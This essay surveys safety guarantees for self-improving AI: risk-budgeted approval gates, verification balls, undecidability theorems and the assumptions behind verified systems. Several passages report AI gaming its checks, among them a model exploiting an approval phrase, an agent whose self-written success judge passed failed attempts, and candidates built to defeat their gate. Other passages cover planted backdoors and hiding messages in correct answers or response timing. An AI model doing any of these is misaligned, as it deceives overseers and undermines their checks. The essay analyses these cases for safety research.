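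The argument doesn't cover risks that fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum, such as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$. Raising these to a power below 1 makes their sum infinite, so the bound no longer limits anything. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate may then meet both conditions. In the Gaussian example it does, because the ratio $t_n/\delta_n$ grows roughly like $e^{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$, which eventually exceeds any power of $\ln n$. An imperfect gate can therefore allow endless improvement at finite risk, though very slowly.

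### A million proposals

Scrivens also calculates the most that a gate can achieve over $N$ proposals if the false-acceptance rates add up to a risk budget $B$. In the Gaussian example, the best gate accepts every score above some threshold. If $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$, then

$$t=\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+1\bigr).$$

Each further unit of risk gains less than the one before, so the best plan divides the budget equally among the proposals. The largest possible total is therefore

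$$N\,\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+1\bigr).$$

For a million proposals and a budget of 1, $\delta$ is one in a million. The threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score and 3.75 above the average safe score. About 87 in a million safe changes score that high. If the budget is 0.01, that falls to about 2 in a million.

| Safe changes proposed | Accepted on average, budget 1 | Accepted on average, budget 0.01 |
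|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 2.0 |

A budget of 1 allows a large risk of accepting an unsafe proposal. If all million proposals were unsafe, the chance of accepting none would be $(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 37%, compared with 99% for a budget of 0.01. The 87 acceptances are for the opposite case, in which every proposal is safe. If half the proposals were safe, the gate would accept about 44 safe ones and have a 61% chance of never accepting an unsafe one.

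These totals hold however the company divides the budget over time, so a slowly falling schedule can't beat them.

### Buying more evidence

The ceiling assumes that the gate has no more information about the millionth change than about the first. If the company instead runs $k$ independent tests on every change, each separating safe from unsafe changes by one standard deviation, the average score separates them by $\sqrt k$ standard deviations. With 23 tests, a gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million accepts just over half the safe ones, so out of a million safe changes it accepts more than 500,000 instead of 87. For a budget of 0.01, 32 tests are enough to accept over half.

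In general, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. A company that slowly increases the amount of testing per change can therefore allow endless improvement at finite total risk. This is consistent with Scrivens, whose theorem for changing distributions assumes a fixed limit on how well the evidence separates them. But the tests have to make independent errors, because twenty-three tests that all miss the same fault are no better than one at detecting it.

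Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use growing evidence to replace the Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful. Their gate works as follows:

1. A proposer, which may use all earlier results, chooses a candidate version and freezes it.
2. The gate assigns the $k$th attempt an error allowance, for example $\alpha_k=0.05/[k(k+1)]$. This gives 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and so on, for a total of 5%.
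3. The current version and the candidate face the same freshly drawn test cases.
4. The gate installs the candidate only if a statistical test at level $\alpha_k$ shows that its average score is higher.

The chance that the gate ever installs a version no better than the one it replaces is then at most 5%, however many attempts there are, because the chances of error at each attempt add up to no more than 5%. This guarantee holds only if nothing the system can modify has access to the test data, the scoring or the record of how much of the 5% remains.

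Because the allowance shrinks, later attempts need more evidence. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, 9,500 test cases are enough to give a five-point improvement a 90% chance of acceptance on the first attempt, but the thousandth attempt takes about 25,000. If the company limits the size of the test, improvement stalls. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations, even the best possible test would accept a modest improvement 62% of the time on the first attempt, 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth. The paper proves that in such settings the expected total number of acceptances is finite, which is the obstacle Scrivens found.

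In 2,000 simulated runs of a numerical task, a gate that relied on eight comparisons per change accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate accepted no such changes, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate with a 5% allowance on every attempt also accepted none and used slightly fewer comparisons than the statistical gate, so this experiment doesn't show that a shrinking allowance is worth having. In a trial with a real image classifier, the statistical gate accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, then rejected one whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on fresh test draws.

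Strict gates can also prevent a lot of learning. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated pushing task in which a conservative gate admitted no updates and a less conservative one admitted 31.6% of them. In separate runs, a system that adopted every update learned better than one using either gate.

The main limitation for safety is that the test certifies only an average score. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

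### Risk budgets in medicine

Medical statisticians had already worked on risk budgets across versions, because diagnostic software is far easier to update than a drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied "bio-creep", in which a series of approved updates gradually makes a product worse. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies with no error guarantee. Policies that limited errors over the whole series controlled it while still approving most of the useful updates.

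These limits assume that the data distribution stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that work when it shifts. It criticises methods that guarantee results only relative to the best available series of updates, because that series may be poor and the error bounds are too wide to be useful over realistic periods.

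Some gates limit the proportion of errors instead of the chance of making any error. *BRIDGE* (2026), a gate for clinical models, calculates an upper bound on the share of accepted updates that are false improvements. A hospital may find that useful, but if the gate keeps accepting updates forever, even a constant share of 1% means an unlimited number of bad updates.

### Accepting only changes inside a proved region

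A gate can avoid using up a risk budget by accepting only changes that a proof already covers. For the steel store, we proved that the stock stays in its safe range if the agent closes between 1/3 and 5/3 of the gap each week. A gate that accepts only retrained agents within that interval never accepts an unsafe one.

Scrivens applies the same idea to neural networks. Suppose a robot's controller has parameters $\theta_0$, and in every scenario on a fixed list the robot stays at least a distance $m$ from all obstacles. Suppose also that changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the robot's path by at most $Ld$. The gate accepts new parameters $\theta$ only if

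$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|<\frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then moves by less than $m$, so the robot still misses every obstacle. Here $\delta$ is zero at every step, and the gate can keep accepting changes forever, as long as they stay in this ball around $\theta_0$.

The verification gate avoids the theorem's limit because the ball contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, which violates the theorem's overlap assumption. Scrivens concludes that the limit applies to every classifier but not to verification, yet this gate is also a classifier, since it accepts or rejects changes according to a measurement. Whether a gate can avoid the limit depends on the information available to it. A proof can identify a region that contains no unsafe changes, which a noisy test score usually can't do.

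Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 weights added for fine-tuning. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes, and all 50 changes that Scrivens sampled inside the ball were safe. But "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, so a "safe" model could still give dangerous advice.

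The constant $L$ was also an estimate, obtained from changes in 100 random directions and multiplied by five for caution. An untested direction could have a larger effect. The 35.2% also depends partly on an arbitrary choice, because Scrivens capped the radius at half the size of the original weights. The formula $m/L$ would have given a radius almost 40 times as large.

### The companion experiments

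*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compares the two kinds of gate on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 classifier gates failed the two conditions. One neural network classified its training examples perfectly, but then accepted about 26% of unsafe changes and 33% of safe ones. Another gate, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42.

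These failures add less to the theorem than you might expect from their number, because any gate with a constant error rate has infinite total risk, however low that rate is. The measured separations are more informative, at only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations in three standard robot simulations. At a separation of 0.091, a risk budget of 1 would allow fewer than two accepted improvements from a million proposals.

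The ball gate accepted all 500 changes proposed to the same controller. All were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same result. But Scrivens made these changes about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. At the original size, the ball gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million.

To move further, the system can go to the edge of its ball, verify the new controller and draw another ball around it. A simulated robot arm did this ten times, and its controller moved on average 17 times the radius of the first ball. The safety margin grew because "safe" meant earning enough reward, and the changes were raising that reward. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin in a typical run fell from 0.046 to 0.001, and the balls shrank until the controller was barely moving. In one of five runs with obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe changes,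 which a valid bound would have ruled out.

Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The ball gate accepted 158 of 200 steps without further testing, and the other 42 all passed a safety test of ten prompts. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 models sent for testing failed, and so did the final model. The ball gate accepted almost the same share of steps in both experiments. A certified distance from an approved model is therefore no stronger evidence of safety than the test used to approve that model.

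### When the system outgrows the gate

All the calculations above treat a gate's error rates as known, but a company measures them on versions it already has. A better agent may make subtler mistakes, and training may lead it towards mistakes the gate misses.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of programs and models that score language models' answers during training. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a fixed verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. In another, a language model learned that a certain opening phrase won approval, and 94% of its outputs became just that phrase. A low initial error rate gives little protection, because training makes a rare mistake common once it earns a reward. Random errors are less dangerous, since the model can't learn to trigger them.

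A gate can also fail because the system wrote it. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents that improve robots, let agents save tools for later tasks. One agent saved a program for judging whether an attempt had succeeded. The program later passed 699 attempts, about 91% of which had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program. Three runs are too few to establish how much of the difference the program caused.

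Luo and colleagues recommend keeping an independent measure of success that the system can't alter, and using it to test each new version of the judge. They also recommend recording which versions each safety check covered, and marking the affected checks as out of date when the system changes. The purchasing company would therefore regularly test the gate on new cases whose outcomes the company already knows, including failures produced by the latest agent. If the gate misses more failures than before, the company has to recalculate how much of its risk budget it has used.

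## What does undecidability rule out?

The company would not need an imperfect approval test if it had a program that could read the code of any proposed agent and always correctly determine whether that agent would keep to its spending limit. No such program can exist, even with unlimited time and memory. Theorems of this kind are correct, but they rule out much less than several papers claim when they conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

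### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, whether a given program eventually stops on a given input, is undecidable. If a checker always got this right, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

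Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for each input. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property.

To prove it, suppose that a program that never produces any output lacks the property, and let $q$ be a program that has it. For any program $M$ and input $w$, write a new program that does the following with its own input $y$:

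1. It runs $M$ on $w$ and ignores the result.
2. It runs $q$ on $y$.

If $M$ stops on $w$, the new program behaves exactly like $q$, so it has the property. If $M$ never stops, the new program never reaches the second step and produces no output, so it lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, as with "never orders above the limit", the same argument works with a $q$ that lacks it.

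*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared. A test of a million steps finds nothing wrong. A proof of the conjecture would certify this program, but no algorithm can settle every case of this kind.

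The gatekeeper in that paper may read the code and run it for any length of time. If a program ever takes the forbidden action, running it will eventually reveal this, but no procedure can eventually confirm every safe program. For secrecy and for "answers every request", no procedure can confirm all the compliant programs, and none can confirm all the violations. Some of the limits on runtime monitors described earlier therefore remain even when the monitor can also read the code.

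### Permissions that can spread

Computer security researchers reached this limit decades before AI safety researchers did. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies systems in which users and programs can pass permissions to one another. It represents these permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and a set of rights in each cell. If certain rights are present, a command can add or remove rights, or create or destroy rows and columns.

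Suppose the purchasing agent can create sub-agents and delegate some of its rights to them. The company wants to know whether a sub-agent could ever obtain the right to make payments. No algorithm can answer this for every such system, because the table can simulate any computer. Each new row acts as another memory cell, the rights in that row record the cell's contents, and one special right appears only if the simulated program reaches its final state. Harrison and colleagues also proved that, for some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting table.

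The question becomes decidable if commands can't create new rows or columns, because the number of possible tables is then finite. It can still be very hard to answer, since Harrison and colleagues proved that this restricted version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, although few realistic systems are that simple. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects a part of the original analysis of this case that wrongly ignored deletions. A more practical design soon followed the original analysis. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook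 chapter.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, since it means only that they must consider restricted or individual cases. The purchasing company can easily restrict its commands so that none ever adds the right to make payments to any cell. That right then can't spread, however many sub-agents the agent creates.

### Containing a superintelligence

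*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Turing's result to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The paper defines containing it as preventing it from acting whenever its program would harm humans, and allowing it to act otherwise. That requires deciding whether a program $R$, given the state of the world $D$, will harm humans, which the paper calls the harming problem. A program that carries out an arbitrary computation and then harms humans does harm exactly when the computation stops. Solving the harming problem would therefore solve the halting problem, so the harming problem is undecidable.

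That proof is about arbitrary programs, but anyone trying to contain a superintelligence would be dealing with a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that at least one of its available actions harms humans. They reject limiting which programs it can run because they expect problems such as epidemics and climate change to require full generality.

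*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, disputes this step. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers can prove properties of a particular program, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind. CSER adds that even a very capable AI could be designed not to run arbitrary subroutines, though its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice.

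We can go further than CSER does, because an AI that runs arbitrary programs can still be limited in the actions it takes. The payment service would reject orders above the limit no matter what programs the purchasing agent ran. No comparable service exists for "harm" in general because nobody can specify harm precisely, which is a separate problem from undecidability.

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that any method of deciding whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. Those errors don't have to be dangerous. A checker that approves only programs with a valid safety proof also makes mistakes, but only by rejecting safe programs.

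*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from components already proved to have a given property, using only operations that preserve it. It also calls for every system to halt. An ordinary neural network does so automatically, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. A "judge" program can then examine each output and replace any it rejects with an acceptable default.

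This works for a single output, but to enforce a spending limit over a long run, the judge would also need to keep a running total, as the payment service does. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

### When a candidate can run its own judge

A self-improving system could have a reason to produce programs like the ones in these proofs, even though they look contrived. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) considers a gate that must accept or reject each proposed replacement for an agent. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

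Suppose the current agent scores 0 on a task, and a candidate begins by running the gate on the candidate's own code. The candidate then gives an answer that scores 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate has therefore either accepted a change that is no improvement or rejected an improvement, so no gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

Moser and colleagues rule out several ways round this:

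- Asking the gate only to find one improvement in a list, whenever the list contains one, is also impossible in general. The list might contain one such candidate and otherwise only copies of the current agent.
- Random decisions don't help if the gate must be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. A deterministic program could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict.
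- Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults people, although people can make mistakes of their own.

A time limit removes the paradox. Suppose the score counts only what a candidate does within $T$ steps, and the gate runs each candidate for that long. The gate then takes more than $T$ steps, so a candidate that runs the gate runs out of time and scores 0. If the list of proposals is finite, the gate can find an improvement in the time-limited score whenever the list contains one.

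That score may be a poor guide, however. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, an agent can at first solve all of, say, ten tasks, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes it fast at one more task and unable to do another. After five updates, its time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate was correct by its own standard to accept every update. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

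Even with a time limit, checking can be slow. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs a checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that finishes well within the time limit is wrong about this program. So in the worst case, a checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox for the whole period.

### Must a certified system stop changing?

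Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which he models as a computable update rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that if the rule makes some safe programs unsafe and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status. He infers that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he classes as narrow AI.

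The purchasing agent behind its payment service is a counterexample. Even if the company retrains the agent every week and its behaviour never settles, induction shows that total spending stays within the limit, as long as the company prevents updates from changing or bypassing the service. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a shield can fall outside his theorem, because updates to the shielded system may never make a safe system unsafe. He says the drawback is some loss of capacity for self-improvement, but the payment service restricts only what the agent can spend, not what it learns.

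The inference fails even for update rules that the theorem covers. Suppose each agent answers "on" or "off" to a certain test question. Every update wraps the old agent in a layer that passes on its answer. The layer also redirects each of the old agent's orders to the next supplier on a circular list, without changing the amount. If the answer is "on", the layer places an additional order above the limit.

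This rule makes some safe agents unsafe. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves safety, because that would require predicting how every program answers the question. (The theorem's exact conditions also require a "safe" agent to respond to every request.) But the company only needs an answer for this one sequence of agents. If the first agent is safe and answers "off", a short induction shows that every later version is safe too, even though its choice of suppliers never stops changing.

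Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another only moves the problem, because a supervisor that can fully audit a general AI must itself be general. The payment service avoids this because it tracks only a single total, which doesn't require understanding the agent. Gumbau Mezquita further proves that, for any verifier that observes finitely many outputs at each stage, some changing system passes every check while remaining unsafe. That is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that checks a proof about the code.

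His pessimism is more justified for demands such as "the agent chooses good suppliers", which the company has to test again after each retraining.

### An AI that is always right must sometimes abstain

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that three properties are incompatible, using strict definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
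- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, a system $A$ judges whether programs always stop, and $A$ itself always finishes. Let $G$ be a program that runs $A$ on $G$'s own code, loops forever if $A$ declares that $G$ stops, and otherwise stops at once. If $A$ is safe, it can't declare that $G$ stops, because $G$ would then loop forever and the declaration would be false. So $G$ stops. People who trust $A$ can prove this by the same argument, but $A$ has to abstain, so it is not an AGI in this sense.

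The human proof depends on the assumption that $A$ is safe. A second trusted system could use the same assumption to solve the problem, since $G$ doesn't depend on the second system's answer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a safe and trusted AI that outperforms people at almost everything, provided it may decline some questions about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also note that less strict definitions may be compatible and still useful in practice. The definition of "safe" here doesn't cover harmful actions, so an agent could meet it by making only true claims while spending all the company's money.

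### Decidable but out of reach

Every real computer has finite memory, so questions about its behaviour are decidable in principle. In practice, there are often too many cases to check. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states, and a neural network with a 300-bit input has more than $10^{90}$ possible inputs.

Some methods are faster than trying every input, but they may still take too long. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up weighted inputs and replace a negative result with zero. Deciding whether any input makes such a network's output reach a given level is NP-complete. This means that a bad input is quick to check once found, but a fast method that worked for every such network would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

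One of these is satisfiability. Given a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", can we make each variable true or false so that every clause is true? To turn this into a question about a network, give each variable an input $x$ between 0 and 1. For each clause, let $s$ be the sum of its parts, using $x$ for a variable and $1-x$ for its negation. The network then computes

$$c=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)\ \text{ for each clause},\qquad d=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)\ \text{ for each variable}.$$

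The value of $c$ is at most 1, and equals 1 exactly when $s\ge 1$. The value of $d$ is 0 if $x$ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The output is the sum of the $c$'s minus the sum of the $d$'s. With $m$ clauses, the output can reach $m$ only if every $x$ is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A fast and complete verifier for networks would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

This applies to the hardest networks, and solvers can verify some others within minutes, as described earlier. But a designer may also deliberately make a network hard to inspect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed how someone who trains a model could hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the model's output. In one construction, the trigger is a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A customer who can only query the model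 cannot feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor.

Another construction hides a backdoor in particular kinds of model, even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish a model with the backdoor from a clean one. An efficient checker that never accepts a backdoored model of this kind must therefore also reject almost every clean one, since otherwise its verdicts would distinguish the two.

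### The price of soundness

Any sound checker, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, must refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program for any sound checker that works by verifying certificates. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker can't accept any certificate for this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. If the checker's code is $n$ bits long, the program also needs only about $n$ bits. Adding a special rule to approve this program produces a new checker, which refuses another safe program constructed the same way.

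Such programs seem to be rare unless someone creates them deliberately. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, and sound methods classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every known violation. These figures are weak evidence about AI agents, however, because training can favour programs that pass a particular check.

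A company also doesn't have to approve every safe program. It needs a test that accepts every program it is obliged to accept and rejects every program it must refuse. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, and programmers whose safe code fails the check can often rewrite it to pass.

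For the spending limit, the company can do this rewriting automatically by routing any agent's payments through the payment service. An agent that would never have overspent still makes the same purchases, so the company loses no useful behaviour even if the checker refuses the original code.

The loss is greater when the gate requires proof that an update is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any sound gate based on proofs misses infinitely many improvements. In their model, an old agent may score 0 because it runs forever without answering, and no sound proof system can prove this in every case where it is true. The company can avoid some of this loss by requiring proof only for the spending limit and using tests to judge whether the new agent buys well. It will then sometimes install a worse buyer, but that buyer still can't exceed the limit.

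## What happens when the assumptions behind a proof stop being true?

The proof that total spending stays within the limit depends on the payment service adding up every order and on nobody being able to bypass it. A single software update could make either assumption false. The proof remains valid indefinitely, but after such an update it would no longer apply to the company's payment service.

The assumptions behind a guarantee can fail in four places:

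- The world model: a supplier starts adding surcharges after delivery, which the model rules out.
- The specification: the company starts buying abroad, and the rule about the $1,000 limit doesn't cover orders in euros.
- The hardware and software beneath the system: a new version of the database sometimes loses the latest payment when the power fails.
- The people who maintain it: an administrator clears a backlog by giving the agent a second payment account.

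The proof stays correct in all four cases, and rereading it would not reveal that anything had changed.

### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. The systems were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of the same data on several servers.

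| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroyed saved data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, which are the hardest part to get right and have many bugs in mature systems without proofs. Most of the bugs in the verified systems came from false assumptions about what surrounded the verified code. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could make a server replace new data with old.

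The repeated-request bug shows how a specification can be too weak. IronFleet contained code to stop a server from carrying out the same request twice, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. A purchasing system with that fault could pay for the same order twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement.

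One of Verdi's bugs is especially relevant to long deployments. It appeared only when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The leading server then ran out of one kind of memory while listing the missing requests, and crashed. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it would use.

These were research prototypes, and the study left out bugs in the operating system and hardware, so its counts don't give a failure rate for verified software in general.

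Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, show a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs, found by translating random programs with several compilers and comparing the results. Every compiler tested silently mistranslated some valid programs. CompCert, which has a proof of correctness, had six such errors, all in a part that the proof didn't cover. Two further problems arose because CompCert's description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, but another program, the assembler, caught them before they could do harm.

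CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which the researchers could find no mistranslations, even after they had used about six years of processor time to test it.

### A list of what remains to trust

The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish their assumptions. (A kernel is the program that controls the computer's memory and keeps other programs apart.) According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, these include:

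- About 340 lines of low-level code are correct, on one type of processor.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover timing, so a program might still work out a secret from how long certain operations take. A company that relied on this proof to protect its secret bid would have to deal with timing separately.

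The developers regard the list as an advantage, because checking a few specific assumptions is much easier than checking thousands of lines of code. But someone has to keep checking them. If, in the sixth year, a technician installs a new network card that can write directly to memory, the proof applies only if the software that controls the card is also verified, even though the kernel's code hasn't changed.

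### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI that acts in the physical world. In their scheme, "Guaranteed Safe AI", a verifier checks an AI against a specification and a world model. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) explains that the AI's proposals reach the world only through this scheme, so nobody has to verify the AI's own weights.

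The world model needs to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it doesn't need to be exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be sound without specifying the temperature. The bound of 1 tonne on the weekly disturbance to the steel store likewise limits the disturbance without specifying what it will be.

This caution rules out some harmless actions. Ammann suggests certifying that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

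Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme was funding work on a language for writing such world models when Ammann's essay appeared.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI that provably meets human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They reason that tests only show how a system behaves on the inputs someone tried, and an attacker will look for others. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro argues that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark therefore sets the goal of making harm impossible under the laws of physics, which even a superintelligence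 can't break.

This is a good argument that tests alone can't give a guarantee against a capable attacker, but it doesn't establish that a proof can, because the attacker can attack the proof's assumptions instead. Someone who can't defeat the seL4 proof can still measure timing or bribe a technician. The proof helps by reducing the number of places to defend.

### The critics and their answers

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the world. As Ammann quotes him, the proof for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered bugs in the code, but not the landing or a defective transistor. Ammann replies that a sound model can still support useful conclusions about the world, and that a monitor can watch for signs that the model is wrong. I think this reply works for the steel store if the company can justify the bound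 on disturbances, but nobody knows how to write a sound model of supplier behaviour in general that is narrow enough to be useful.

Dickson also asks how buyers can know that their machine is the one the proof covers. Ammann proposes tying the certificate to a particular system with cryptography and using tamper-resistant hardware, which buyers must then trust.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes three objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*:

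- Even small language models have far too many weights for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but points out that Guaranteed Safe AI verifies proposals against a world model and not the weights.
- A world model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one states them where people can inspect them.
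- AI that serves only as a tool is unstable, since a simple loop that keeps asking it what to do next turns it into an agent. Omohundro replies that this is why infrastructure needs provable protection against agents.

Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro also disagree about machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence missing from a list approved by a biosafety board. That proof is feasible because it leaves the biology to the board, but it would still hold if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake.

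In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but general AI when arguing that they are necessary. For example, it is easy to prove that the purchasing agent will stay within its spending limit, but much of the harm it could do would come from choosing bad suppliers, which no proof covers. Hatfield-Dodds also asks for a working demonstration. Another commenter replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it.

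In response to an essay on provably safe self-driving cars, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich suggested a more modest name for the field, "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety provided that the listed assumptions hold. The essay's author changed its title accordingly. With such a list, researchers could measure progress by how far they shrink it, and buyers would know which assumptions to check during operation.

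### Messages hidden in correct answers

If a problem has many correct solutions, an AI could choose among them to encode hidden instructions for another system, even if its answer is verified. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information.

Over an endless run, those bits add up. A thousand questions allow 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, enough for a short sentence. One commenter on the essay infers that people would have to limit how often they use the system, and notes that it could also send information by answering some questions faster than others. So even this very strict guarantee weakens with use unless someone limits the total.

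### Checking the model during operation

When a world model may be wrong, the main remedy is to compare it with what actually happens. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives the checks for this comparison from the model used in the proof. As long as the measurements pass the checks, the real system is behaving as the model allows, so the proof applies to it. If a check fails, a backup controller takes over.

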